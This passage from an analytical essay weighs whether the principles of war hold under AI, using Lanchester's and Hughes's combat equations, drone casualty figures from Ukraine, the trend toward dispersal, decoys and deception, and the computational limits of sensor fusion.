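Luck makes the flip less abrupt in small battles, and in an exactly even fight between two groups of 100, it leaves the winner with about 33 survivors on average. In bigger battles luck tends to cancel out. By the same approximation, a 1% edge wins 73% of battles between forces of 10,000 and practically all battles between forces of a million. This gives some support to Payne's suggestion that a slightly better algorithm might completely defeat a slightly worse one. But the calculation treats each casualty as an independent random event. Bad weather or a mistaken order affects a whole army at once, and those effects don't average out in larger forces.

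The machine gun is an example of both one-sided advantage and stalemate. Wirtz quotes Hilaire Belloc's couplet about colonial war, "Whatever happens, we have got the Maxim and they have not." By the end of 1914 both sides on the Western Front had machine guns, and for years the line barely moved. The weapon and the principles of war were much the same in both cases.

### The same argument in geology

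Geologists argued over a similar inference in the 1830s. Charles Lyell held that the laws of nature had never changed, and he took this to support his view that floods, earthquakes and mountain-building had always been about as intense as they are now. *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow, 2026) quotes two colleagues who agreed that the laws were constant but rejected his conclusion about intensity. Adam Sedgwick complained in 1831 that Lyell had confused the "immutable and primary laws of matter" with the changeable results of combining them. Roderick Murchison saw evidence in the rocks of causes much more intense than any people had witnessed.

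T. H. Huxley later compared the Earth to a clock. The pendulum swings steadily, but the same mechanism makes the hammer strike suddenly, and someone could rig the hammer to set off a barrel of gunpowder.

Modern geologists still hold that physical laws are constant, but they accept that the pace of change can vary. *Discorditarianism* (2026), a paper on interpreting the geological record, describes a revised form of catastrophism as still important in geology. During the last ice age, for example, enormous floods carved channels across what is now eastern Washington State through the same physical processes that operate in any stream.

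### Adaptation and induction

Unlike rocks, armies learn from disasters. Most strategists consider an opponent's reactions part of the nature of war, so a defender of continuity can say that their view already included the missing premise. Each side will try to reduce any advantage the other gains, for the reasons Gray gave.

I think this is the best reply the continuity side has.

It does limit how long an advantage can last, but not how large the advantage becomes first. A larger advantage leaves the loser less time to learn from it. If the enemy's fighters stay the same while one side's improve, then under the square law the battle ends about eleven times sooner when the improved fighters are 4 times as effective as the enemy's than when they are 1.01 times as effective.

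A state that loses one army can often raise another, so a single defeat doesn't necessarily decide a war. In Ukraine each side has often adapted to the other's innovations in less than twelve weeks, and neither could win the war in that time. If an attacker could win in six weeks, the defender would be much less likely to adapt in time.

Continuity writers can also appeal to induction. A principle that has held through the introduction of horses, gunpowder and aircraft deserves some trust. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in a row. If the principles had held through ten major changes in weapons, they would have an 11 in 12 chance of holding through the next, provided the next was like the others.

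This record is evidence that the principles will survive AI, and forecasters of a decisive advantage can accept that. But it gives no reason to expect AI's effects to be small, because it includes some very large effects. Payne thinks nuclear weapons left the psychological essence of strategy intact, yet he also describes them as a profound break that reshaped the distribution of power. If the principles survived the arrival of nuclear weapons, their survival under AI would not rule out a very sudden change in what one state can do to another.

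### Whether the principles rule anything out

Bernard Brodie, one of the first American theorists of nuclear strategy, argued in a 1949 essay that military writers kept the principles unchanging by wording them vaguely. If the principles survived new weapons, he argued, it would be because they had "little applicability or meaning for the questions that really matter" (reprinted in *Strategic Studies*, Mahnken and Maiolo, 2008).

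His example was a Canadian rule that called for a balanced use of forces and a judicious use of resources to concentrate effectively at the decisive time and place. No defeat could count against this rule, because one can always say that the losing general misjudged the balance or the place.

At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral Halsey followed the maxim "Don't divide the fleet" and took ninety ships after a Japanese force of sixteen, leaving other urgent tasks undone. Brodie blamed the maxim, but a believer in the principle of concentration could just as easily say that Halsey broke that principle, because the decisive point was somewhere else.

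The lists of principles have changed too. Antoine-Henri Jomini, writing on war in the early nineteenth century, thought the principles were the same for all weapons, times and places. According to *No More Principles of War?* (Glenn 1998), the US Army issued nine "immutable" principles in 1921, dropped them after 1928, brought back seven in 1939 and returned to nine in 1949. The meaning of concentration also changed once technology let scattered units mass their fire, and a similar change later occurred in British doctrine.

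Principles can also conflict. Alloui-Cros (2022), in *What is the Utility of the Principles of War?*, compares them to rules of thumb in chess, where a player may have to choose between keeping a sound pawn structure and moving pieces to active squares. He values them because weighing one against another trains a strategist's judgement. That is a good reason to teach the principles, but because using them depends on a general's skill in choosing between them, they cannot predict who will win.

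Even under an exact law, the best strategy depends on the army's aim. Slavík and Švígler consider an army that must decide how to allocate its soldiers among several battlefields. Under the square law, if it only wants to save as many of them as possible, it should put them all on one battlefield. If it also has to win everywhere, it should spread them in proportion to the number needed at each battlefield.

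Evidence could refute some of the principles. The square law, for example, predicts how many fighters the winner should have left, and a historian could check that figure against a real battle. Brodie himself granted that the vaguer rules have some content, since leaders have often proposed scattering their forces and have sometimes done it. But the principles still don't support the forecast of gradual change, because the loosely worded ones fit any outcome and the precise ones predict an outcome only after someone supplies the ratio of effectiveness.

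Payne's account suggests another weakness in the induction. Every war in the record had human minds on both sides, so no number of cases can show how much the results depended on that. Chimpanzees, wolves and ants also attack in superior numbers, which suggests that the advantage of numbers does not depend on human thought, but their behavior does not show how a human staff would fare against a machine.

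### Which past cases AI belongs with

A forecaster can start from how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar cases, called a reference class, instead of reasoning from principles. AI fits into at least three reference classes with very different histories.

| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Tanks, aircraft carriers, guided bombs | A large advantage for whoever learns to use it first, which fades as rivals catch up |
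| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Slow and uneven change, with the largest gains going to the economies that adopt it best |
| Changes in who thinks | The emergence of the modern human mind | A huge and possibly permanent shift |

CSET compares AI with earlier revolutions in military affairs, including carrier aviation. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, and CSET attributes the American advantage to better ways of organising and using them. CSET expected AI to bring evolutionary change over the next decade or so, partly because neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI. The forecast also relied on how brittle AI was at the time, and that part is now dated.

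AI arguably also belongs in the same group as electricity. Payne notes that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has no clear boundary, and that armies can use it for logistics, personnel and weapon design as well as for fighting. Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but American factories saw the largest productivity gains only in the 1920s, after many owners had reorganised them around electric motors. If AI spread through armies that slowly, rivals would have plenty of time to respond.

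Payne counts only one earlier change in who does the thinking, the human cognitive explosion. One case is not enough to estimate how often such changes happen. It is also a poor guide to how quickly another would unfold, since modern humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world.

A forecast can depend more on the choice of reference class than on how carefully the forecaster counts cases within each class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting decisive lead follows 2% of new weapons, no general-purpose technologies, and half of all changes in who does the thinking. A forecaster who gives these classes weights of 60%, 30% and 10% gets a chance of about 6%. Five of those six percentage points come from the third class, which has only one past case, so a more careful history of tanks and carriers would hardly change the forecast.

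This makes it easy to choose cases that suit a conclusion. Mahnken and Maiolo summarise two errors that William Fuller, of the US Naval War College, found in how strategists draw lessons from history. The first, "linear projection", is to assume that the next war will continue the pattern of the last, and the second, the "significant exception", is to explain away any war that does not fit. A writer who argues for continuity but sets nuclear weapons aside as a special case makes the second error, as does one who forecasts decisive advantage by citing the Gulf War and dismissing Ukraine.

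### What would count against each view

The claim that the principles are constant would be weakened if forces that scattered their effects and gave up surprise repeatedly beat opponents of similar size and quality that did neither. The test would be valid only if analysts defined concentration before the fighting, so that they could not redefine it afterward to fit the winner.

The claim that AI's effects will be gradual could be wrong even if the principles held. The clearest evidence against it would be a state using AI to keep inflicting lopsided losses on a rival that had the money, industry and time to respond. A quick victory over a much weaker country would be weak evidence, because the United States quickly defeated Iraq in 1991 without advanced AI.

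The forecast of decisive advantage is harder to test because it mostly concerns systems more capable than any that armies have, but its early steps are easier to check. It would look much weaker if AI did most of the research at the leading laboratories and new weapons still took as long to design, test and build as they do now. It would also look weaker if a country kept a clear lead in AI for several years but gained only advantages that its rivals soon matched. Some of the signs CSET suggested watching for could support the forecast, such as learning methods that need less computing power and new military doctrine built around AI.

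Payne's view would lose support if machines that had learned strategy without human writing still showed loss aversion and a concern for prestige, or if they made much the same choices as human commanders given the same information and time. Armies could test the second possibility in war games but would have good reasons to keep the results secret.

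## Whether concentrating force still pays

Historians have daily figures for strength and losses in a few large battles, so analysts can check whether either of Lanchester's laws describes what happened.

### How well Lanchester's laws fit real battles

Lanchester's equations mostly fit historical battles badly. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (Das, 2019) reviews several attempts to fit them. Fricker studied the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive of December 1944, and concluded that neither law described it adequately. Lucas and Turkes tried many versions of the equations on the Ardennes and Kursk, and none of the classical laws fitted consistently. Turkes had also found that a wide variety of versions could fit the Kursk data, so those data can't show which version is right. Hartley and Helmbold got poor results from the square law for the Inchon–Seoul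 campaign of 1950 unless they divided it into smaller engagements.

One reason the simple laws may fit poorly is that they give each side a fixed effectiveness for the whole battle. At Kursk, the ground, the minefields and the attacking side kept changing, and so did the ratio of losses. By Das's account, the Soviets lost 315 tanks to the Germans' 108 on 8 July 1943, about three to one, and 414 to 98 at Prokhorovka a few days later, more than four to one. Das gets better fits by treating tanks and artillery separately and dividing the battle into stages, though adding adjustable numbers to a model nearly always improves its fit.

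MacKay describes a more general formula, in which a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power *p* and its own numbers raised to a power *q*. A side's strength is then proportional to its numbers raised to the power 1 + *p* − *q*, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles suggested values of 0.45 for *p* and 0.75 for *q*, which give a power of only 0.7. Doubling an army would then make it about 62% stronger.

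Taken literally, this weakens the case for concentrating force. If 100 fighters met two groups of 50 in turn, about 26 would survive the first fight and then lose the second. Under the square law, the same 100 would win both fights with 71 left.

But these figures cover whole armies over days or weeks, and concentration happens locally. Campaign totals can be equal even when one army won by having three times the enemy's strength at one village. MacKay adds that good records usually come from battles that were strings of small engagements, and that records are hard to keep in the constant mêlée the square law assumes. The data are therefore strong evidence against the square law as a description of campaigns, but only weak evidence against the advice to be stronger at the chosen point. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, criticizes combat models more broadly, saying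 that very little is known empirically about how combat works.

### Hughes's salvo equations

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, published his equations in 1995 for missiles, which arrive in bursts instead of Lanchester's steady stream of fire. For one salvo from each side they are:

Δ*B* = (α*A* − *b*₃*B*) / *b*₁ and Δ*A* = (β*B* − *a*₃*A*) / *a*₁

Δ*B* is the number of ships in fleet B that a salvo from fleet A disables, and Δ*A* is the number in fleet A that a salvo from fleet B disables. The top of each fraction is the number of accurate missiles fired minus the number intercepted, and the bottom is the number of hits needed to disable each target. A negative result counts as zero, and no fleet can lose more ships than it has. The table defines the other terms and gives values for a fight between two large ships and four small boats.

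| | Large ships | Small boats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessels | *A* = 2 | *B* = 4 |
| Accurate missiles each fires in a salvo | α = 6 | β = 3 |
| Incoming missiles each can intercept | *a*₃ = 2 | *b*₃ = 1 |
| Hits needed to disable each | *a*₁ = 2 | *b*₁ = 1 |

Each fleet can launch 12 missiles and intercept four of the other's, so eight hit whichever side fires first. Four hits would be enough to disable both large ships or every boat. The side that fires first therefore destroys the other and loses nothing. If both fire before either salvo lands, neither fleet survives.

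The large ships are twice as good as the boats in all three respects but half as numerous, so the fleets are exactly even under these equations. They are also even under the square law if one ignores interception. But an even fight under Lanchester's assumptions is slow and ruins both sides, while an even fight with salvos can end in a complete victory for the side that finds the other first.

Concentration still matters in this model, and in one respect it matters more. The next table shows what happens if only some of the boats fire together.

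| Boats firing together | Missiles | Intercepted | Hits | Large ships disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Three boats that attack at the same moment disable both ships, while four that attack one after another achieve nothing as long as the ships have enough interceptors.

The boats don't have to be close together to do this. Suppose they spread out, and the large ships find and destroy only two of them. The other two can still fire six missiles and disable one ship. If all four had been in sight, the large ships would have destroyed them all.

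The case for dispersing depends on attack being stronger than defence. If each large ship could intercept six missiles instead of two, the pair would stop all 12 by staying together. If they separated too far to protect each other, the boats could fire all 12 at one ship, which would stop only six and be lost. According to Davis, Hughes had set out to argue for fewer, more capable ships and found the opposite. When missiles outmatch defences, a weaker fleet that is spread out can destroy a stronger one with its first salvo.

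### Davis's case for brief concentration

Davis, a US Army special forces colonel, applied this reasoning to land warfare in December 2025. He argues that cheap drones have created a "mass effect", in which an army still needs many troops in one place to take or hold a position, but drones make massed troops easy to find and kill.

He borrows two terms from the British researcher Jack Watling. In the "zone of contestation", neither side can find and target the other while staying out of range itself. Troops there should disperse, as Hughes's equations suggest. To attack, a commander first has to blind or destroy the enemy's sensors and drones around the objective, which opens a "zone of opportunity". The troops then gather quickly and take the position while numbers count as Lanchester described. They must scatter again before the enemy's drones return, because a company that stays bunched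 together is likely to be destroyed.

The argument relies heavily on prices. For the price of one Javelin, the standard American anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies into the target using a video feed. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, that is 13 successful strikes, at over four times the Javelin's range. Davis calculates that a single operator could attack an approaching tank six times before it came close enough to shoot back.

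Davis treats all of these drones as salvo weapons, which is debatable. Crews often fly FPV drones one at a time, so many crews working through a day produce something closer to Lanchester's stream of aimed fire. The advice for the troops under attack is the same either way, but the distinction matters to the attacker, who can get good results by sending drones steadily in small numbers if the targets have no defences, but needs a large simultaneous attack if they do.

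### Two centuries of spreading out

Armies were dispersing long before drones. In the 1960s the American historian Trevor Dupuy devised an index of how many people a weapon could kill or disable in a given time. *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026) gives some of the scores.

| Weapon | Dupuy's lethality index |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic musket | 47 |
| Breech-loading rifle of the late 1800s | 229 |
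| Machine gun of the Second World War | 17,980 |
| 155 mm howitzer of the Second World War | about 500,000 |

The machine gun scored 382 times as high as the musket, and the howitzer about 125 times as high as a Napoleonic field gun. Dupuy also estimated that 100,000 soldiers occupied about 20 square kilometres in Napoleon's time and about 2,750 in the Second World War, roughly 137 times as much. The area per soldier therefore grew by about as much as the power of artillery.

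Commanders still concentrated their forces during those years. At Kursk the Germans sent more than 500 tanks in one thrust towards Oboyan. But even concentrated forces had become much thinner, because each weapon could reach further and do more, and Dougherty expects this to continue. He thinks precision will make weapons 100 to 1,000 times as lethal as unguided ones, so armies will have to concentrate their effects on a target while keeping their troops apart. He calls this "effective mass".

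Armies can probably spread out only so far. If the area per soldier grew another hundredfold from its Second World War level, it would be nearly three square kilometres. Soldiers that far apart could watch the ground and call in fire, but they could hardly stop anyone from walking through.

### The numbers from Ukraine

Troops are already dispersed along parts of the front in Ukraine. Rob Lee, a former US Marine at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that Russia often sends soldiers forward one or two at a time. Some walk ten kilometres past the supposed front line. Ukrainian infantry have orders not to shoot at them unless necessary, so Lee asked what ground those infantry actually hold.

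Lee asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders or their intelligence officers what share of casualties drones cause. The most common answer was 80%, and the answers ranged from 75 to 95%. One brigade commander thought artillery had caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023. If these estimates are roughly right, drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties within about two years.

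Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, gives a similar figure in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). He writes that drone units make up 20% of the force and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties. On those figures, each soldier in a drone unit inflicts, on average, about 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. But this comparison overstates the drones' contribution because, as Lee explains, artillery destroys the trees that hide infantry and drives troops along routes where drones are waiting.

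The 80% figure is also partly a result of dispersal, because armies have little reason to fire a howitzer at one man if a drone can drop a grenade on him. Lee says artillery is still the main killer when infantry attack in large groups, and gives an example from Russia's Kursk region, where North Korean troops fought on Russia's side. At first, so many Russian drones were overhead that the Ukrainians could not use their guns effectively, and the North Koreans attacked in platoons. When the guns could fire again, the North Koreans took heavy casualties and switched to smaller squads. Much as Davis would predict, massed attacks worked there as long as Russian drones suppressed the Ukrainian guns, and it was artillery, a type of weapon more than a century old, that ended them.

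Estimates of how many armoured vehicles FPV drones destroy conflict. Mandle (2025), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, cites reports that they destroy only 10 to 15% of vehicles, and that mines or missiles have usually stopped the vehicle first. Davis cites a report that FPV drones account for half of Russia's losses of T-90 tanks. Lee estimates that more than half of the losses in armoured assaults come from FPV drones or from mines dropped by other drones. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since a drone-laid mine might stop a tank and an FPV drone burn it an hour later, and either could be counted as the cause of the loss. Greenwood, in *What Military Revolution?*, cites a finding by RUSI, a British defence institute, that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. One Ukrainian brigade told Lee that it used more than 60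 FPV drones against two heavily protected tanks, and that the first tank stopped only because its gearbox blew up.

The dangerous zone extends far behind the front. Davis reports that small, cheap drones consistently reach more than 30 kilometres, and Zagorodnyuk describes a newer class that hits depots, headquarters and reserves 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. Ground advances are correspondingly slow. In January 2026 analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington put the average pace of Russia's main offensives at 15 to 70 metres a day. Lee thought neither side had found a way to take more than a village at a time. The last real breakthrough he could name was Ukraine's 2024 attack into the Kursk region, where the Russians had poorly trained conscripts and few capable drone units.

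### From bodies to firepower

In Ukraine, troops scatter, but commanders still concentrate firepower wherever they want a result. The evidence doesn't show that armies do better when they scatter both troops and fire than when they concentrate either, which would refute the case for concentration. Lee describes the usual support for a Ukrainian assault group of four to eight soldiers as one FPV team, one team with a night bomber and two with small scouting drones. There are two or three drone operators for every infantryman in the attack. This is a tiny force by the traditional measure of troop numbers, but it has a great deal of firepower for the few hundred metres it has to cross.

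The larger attacks on cities and power stations follow the same principle. Zagorodnyuk writes that Russia has sent almost 1,000 long-range drones in a single night to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. This is sensible under Hughes's equations, because many drones at once can overwhelm a defence that can stop a few every night. Evidence could still show that concentrating the drones is pointless, if the same number did as much damage when Russia spread them evenly over a month.

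Concentrating force gains much less against scattered infantry. One drone kills or wounds one or two soldiers, and most of ten drones sent at the same pair would be wasted. In this case, losses should roughly follow the linear law. Dispersal protects troops less from a drone that follows one person than from shells fired into an area, but it still makes each soldier harder to find and each attack less worthwhile.

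So armies now partly concentrate firepower instead of soldiers, but at least a few infantry still have to gather briefly to take ground. That fits the wording British doctrine adopted in 2022, but a general who knew only the principle of concentrating force would not have known to break up the battalions.

AI could make it easier to concentrate fire. In 2025 an FPV team usually had four people and flew one drone at a time, so a big simultaneous attack needed many trained crews. In a true swarm the drones coordinate with each other, and one pilot might pick a target and launch hundreds. In Hughes's equations, that would greatly increase the number of missiles each unit fires at once. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, speaking alongside Lee, said that radio interference between so many aircraft was a basic obstacle, and Lee had been hearing for two years that swarms would arrive "this year".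 In *The Art of Swarming* (October 2026), Jensen argued that swarms can restore the offence if armies pair them with a clear idea of how to use them. If so, the stalemate in Ukraine may reflect a period when cheap drones made it hard to mass troops, but nobody could yet mass drones well enough to replace those troops.

### Revolution or evolution

Zagorodnyuk argues that these changes amount to a revolution in military affairs. Precise weapons used to be scarce and expensive, but Ukraine reportedly made and used four million drones in 2025. Control of the air used to mean defeating the enemy's aircraft, but an air force can now control the upper sky and still fail to clear the drones flying a hundred metres above the ground. Armies trained to manoeuvre in large formations take losses before they meet the enemy's ground troops. He thinks the change favours defence for now, unlike most earlier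 revolutions, and is still at an early stage.

Mandle denies that there has been a revolution, mainly because drones have not changed who is winning. Ukraine had a head start, but Russia built its own drone arsenal, and both sides kept losing soldiers. He also expects countermeasures to improve and thinks drones still depend too much on people. Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, uses a similar standard. He thinks a revolution has to give one side a large advantage over its opponent, and neither side in Ukraine has been able to break through and keep advancing.

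Both views can be right, because Zagorodnyuk's evidence is about methods and organisation, while Mandle and Greenwood are looking for a change in relative power. Oddly, though, Mandle and Greenwood's standard would not count a new way of fighting as a revolution if both armies adopted it quickly enough, which would exclude the trench warfare of 1915.

In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) raise a different objection. They called drones the forefront of a military revolution in 2025, but now think drones look decisive mainly because Russia's army is bad at combining infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft. They compare this with medieval cavalry, which they say dominated after Rome fell because no state could still train and pay for disciplined infantry. Swiss pikemen ended cavalry's advantage by restoring that discipline, without any new weapon.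 Salinas and LeVay likewise expect an army that moves fast and controls the air to drive off the drone crews and reduce drones to "deadly nuisances".

Russia's failures in 2022 support them, since its columns outran their supplies and its tanks advanced without enough infantry. But poor Russian manoeuvre can't explain why Ukraine is stuck as well. Lee says that some of Ukraine's best assault units got into serious trouble attacking towards Kursk in the spring of 2025. Neither army has controlled the air, so the war doesn't show how the American air force would change the fighting. Zagorodnyuk points to Iran's drone attacks on US bases and Gulf states, which got through some of the most advanced defences in the world. But those attacks hit fixed sites, and a moving division is a harder target. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that they may be judging the war by a Western preference for quick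 manoeuvre and low casualties.

The military analyst Michael O'Hanlon takes a position between these. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* reports his view that the war has "revolutionized the close fight", and distinguishes this from a revolution in how a country should design its whole force. The distinction is useful for forecasting because drones that make it nearly impossible to cross a field in Donetsk may have less effect on a war fought across the Pacific, where the distances are too great for small drones.

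### Three hundred fighters against 950 drones

In a war of that kind, air forces must also choose between a few excellent aircraft and many cheap ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, suggests that AI will favour the larger, cheaper fleet. An aircraft flown by software needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

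ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's main example, in which 300 autonomous fighters with a nine-to-one advantage in quality face 950 cheaper drones. The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang, and the report treats it as roughly the most a side could hope for against a capable rival. The drones win under the square law but lose under the linear law.

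| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 300 fighters | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| Strength of the 950 drones | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | Drones, with about 304 left | Fighters, with about 194 left |
| Drones needed for an even fight | 900 | 2,700 |

Whether cheap aircraft save money also depends on which law applies. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the 300 fighters cost as much as J-20s, the 900 drones needed to match them under the square law would cost about 64% as much as the fighters. Under the linear law, it would take 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the fighters.

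Under the square law, the nine-to-one advantage compares one fighter with one drone, not the losses on each side. With 950 drones against 300 fighters, the fighters begin by shooting down fewer than three drones for each fighter lost, and the rate gets worse as the battle goes on. If they shot down nine for each loss throughout the battle, a fixed rate of the kind the linear law describes, they would win easily.

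There are good reasons to doubt that the square law applies. MacKay shows that a small, very capable force fighting a large one can always find a target, while most of the larger force can't get into the fight. At least the early part of such a battle may follow the linear law. Air losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War did not follow the square law, and massing aircraft did not bring the kind of advantage Lanchester expected. The Mustangs' success against the Me 262 doesn't settle the question, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and the Americans caught many of the jets as they took off or landed.

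Future swarms might do better than the Mustangs or Spitfires did. Aircraft of that period had trouble bringing all their guns to bear at once, but drones that share what they see and fire missiles from a distance might not have that problem. However, when the fighters also fire missiles, the battle is closer to Hughes's equations than to either of Lanchester's laws. If each of the 300 fighters carried six missiles and two-thirds of them hit, they would score 1,200 hits. That would be enough to destroy all 950 drones before they could fire back, provided the fighters found them first and could shoot from further away. If the drones found the fighters first, their numbers could decide the battle just as quickly.

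## Whether surprise and coordination survive machine sensing and command

In Hughes's equations, a fleet that finds its enemy first can destroy it without loss. Lanchester's two laws leave out this advantage because they assume both sides see equally well, or equally badly, from the start. In 1962 the American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman combined the two laws in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* to describe an ambush.

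### Deitchman's ambush model

Ambushers can see their targets and aim at them. The soldiers they attack can only fire blindly into the woods or buildings where the shots seem to come from. If *A* is the number of ambushers and *B* the number of soldiers, then:

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*

The first equation is the aimed fire of the square law, and the second is the blind fire of the linear law. Here *b* is the rate at which one soldier's fire hits any particular ambusher, which is usually tiny. The steps that led to Lanchester's laws now give:

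2*aA* − *bB*² = constant

The ambushers win if 2*aA* is larger than *bB*² at the start. Suppose 10 of them attack 100 soldiers, and *b* is a thousandth of *a*. Each soldier then scores hits at first at a hundredth of each ambusher's rate. The table compares this with a fight in which everyone can aim and shoots equally well.

| | Ambushers left | Soldiers left |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides aim | 0 | more than 99 |
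| Only the ambushers aim | 5 | 0 |

A small force can therefore beat one ten times its size if it stays hidden. Spreading out helps because, as MacKay points out, the effectiveness of blind fire is inversely proportional to the area it has to cover, so ambushers who occupy twice as much ground halve *b*.

The ambushers' advantage disappears quickly once the soldiers can see them. If half the soldiers are dead by then, about six ambushers remain, and the 50 surviving soldiers can kill them all while probably losing no more than one man. To win outright, the ambushers would have to stay hidden until only about five soldiers were left. Real ambushers usually leave long before that, which fits the British doctrine that surprise is temporary.

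The exposed side's strength still grows with the square of its numbers. With 142 soldiers instead of 100, it would beat the ten ambushers even if it never saw them. Deitchman thought regular troops could beat guerrillas by choosing the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but he found it extremely hard to reduce the large numbers of troops that successful campaigns had needed.

In this model, better sensors turn blind fire into aimed fire. Surprise will therefore survive AI only if the hidden side can still keep its enemy firing blind.

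### The transparent battlefield

American officers have long expected sensors to give the side that is searching a decisive advantage over the side that is hiding. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, recalls that General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted in 1996 that it would become possible in the first quarter of the twenty-first century to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Many analysts now expect AI to make this possible by combining satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals faster than people can. Some of them fear this could expose the missile launchers and submarines that nuclear deterrence relies on.

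In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the book Lin was reviewing, Edward Geist argues that more data will not lift the fog of war, partly because some of it will be false. An army needs a theory of which reports to distrust, and it cannot get that theory from the reports themselves.

Geist also co-wrote the 2026 RAND report that pitted 300 fighters against 950 drones. In it, Burdette and colleagues divide warfare into four competitions that AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. On hiding and finding, they argue that AI may thicken the fog of war.

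Their main idea is a "fog of war machine", software that plans deception. According to ScienceBlog, the software would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal real units on purpose to add confusion. Famous deceptions such as the phantom armies before D-Day often depended on a few talented amateurs. Software could plan deceptions continuously and on a much larger scale.

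The phrase goes back at least to an October 2019 article in War on the Rocks, which proposed a way to trick software that detects fakes. Such software has to learn from genuine examples, so an army could put the telltale flaws of a fake into its own genuine signals to keep the enemy from ever getting a clean example.

Deception already works on people at a very small scale. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a night in January 2025 at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk. The staff did not know who held one trench, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. The fake call revealed who held it. Two minutes later, a drone overhead filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to search the trench, along with an unarmed third person who was apparently their prisoner.

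Russia also uses decoys in its air raids. These foam and wooden drones carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar, and Maurin cites reports that they made up half of the swarms sent against Ukraine. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, so shooting down a decoy may now cost less than building one.

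Maurin runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial reason to believe in them. But he admits that he has only proposed their effect on automated recognition and has not observed it. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a fake.

An older RAND study found that patterns designed to hide objects from AI are hard to make and use outside a laboratory, and that combining different kinds of sensor further reduces the danger they pose. It also found that simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective, so its findings are evidence against one technique more than against deception in general.

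Decoys are useful only while they are hard to tell from the real thing. Suppose a country has 20 missile launchers and 180 decoys, and the enemy's software recognises 90% of the launchers but also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. It will pick out 18 launchers and 18 decoys, so half the strikes will be wasted. If both error rates fall to 1%, it will pick out almost all 20 launchers and only about two decoys. A modest improvement in recognition can therefore defeat a deception that took years to build, though it can also take only modestly better decoys to restore it.

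The hiding side has one lasting advantage in this contest. Lin points out that a state knows its own launchers and decoys better than an attacker does and can test them against simulated attacks in advance, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. American officials also seem to think that deception is currently gaining. In Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, they describe the information environment as much less transparent than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse.

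### What the computing argument establishes

Geist's other reason, which the RAND report also gives, comes from theoretical computer science. Suppose three sensors each report ten objects, and a computer has to work out which reports belong to the same object. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them. With only two sensors there are 3.6 million ways, but a well-known method finds the best match without trying them all. *Machine Learning Methods for Solving Assignment Problems in Multi-Target Tracking* (Emami, 2018) explains that the general version of this problem is "NP-hard". No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

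Nobody can promise that a faster computer will always produce the correct picture in time to act on it. If most computer scientists are right, this limit applies to a superintelligent AI as much as to a laptop.

The result concerns the worst possible cases, which Lin notes a commander may never meet, so it does not show that the hiding side will win. An approximate answer may also be good enough. Tracking objects through a video involves the same NP-hard problem, and *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Framework for Occlusion-Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) presents one of many approximate methods for it.

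Some NP-hard problems are easy to solve exactly at the sizes that occur in practice. Slavík and Švígler proved that dividing an army among several battlefields to inflict the greatest losses is NP-hard. They also gave an exact method that works when the numbers of soldiers are whole numbers, and a computer could run it quickly for an army of any realistic size.

How much the result matters depends on how completely the attacker needs to locate the enemy's weapons. For an artillery commander, finding 80% of the enemy's guns is usually more than enough. A government planning to disarm a nuclear rival needs to be nearly certain of finding every weapon. The argument from complexity is therefore much stronger as a defence of nuclear deterrence than as a prediction about ordinary battles.

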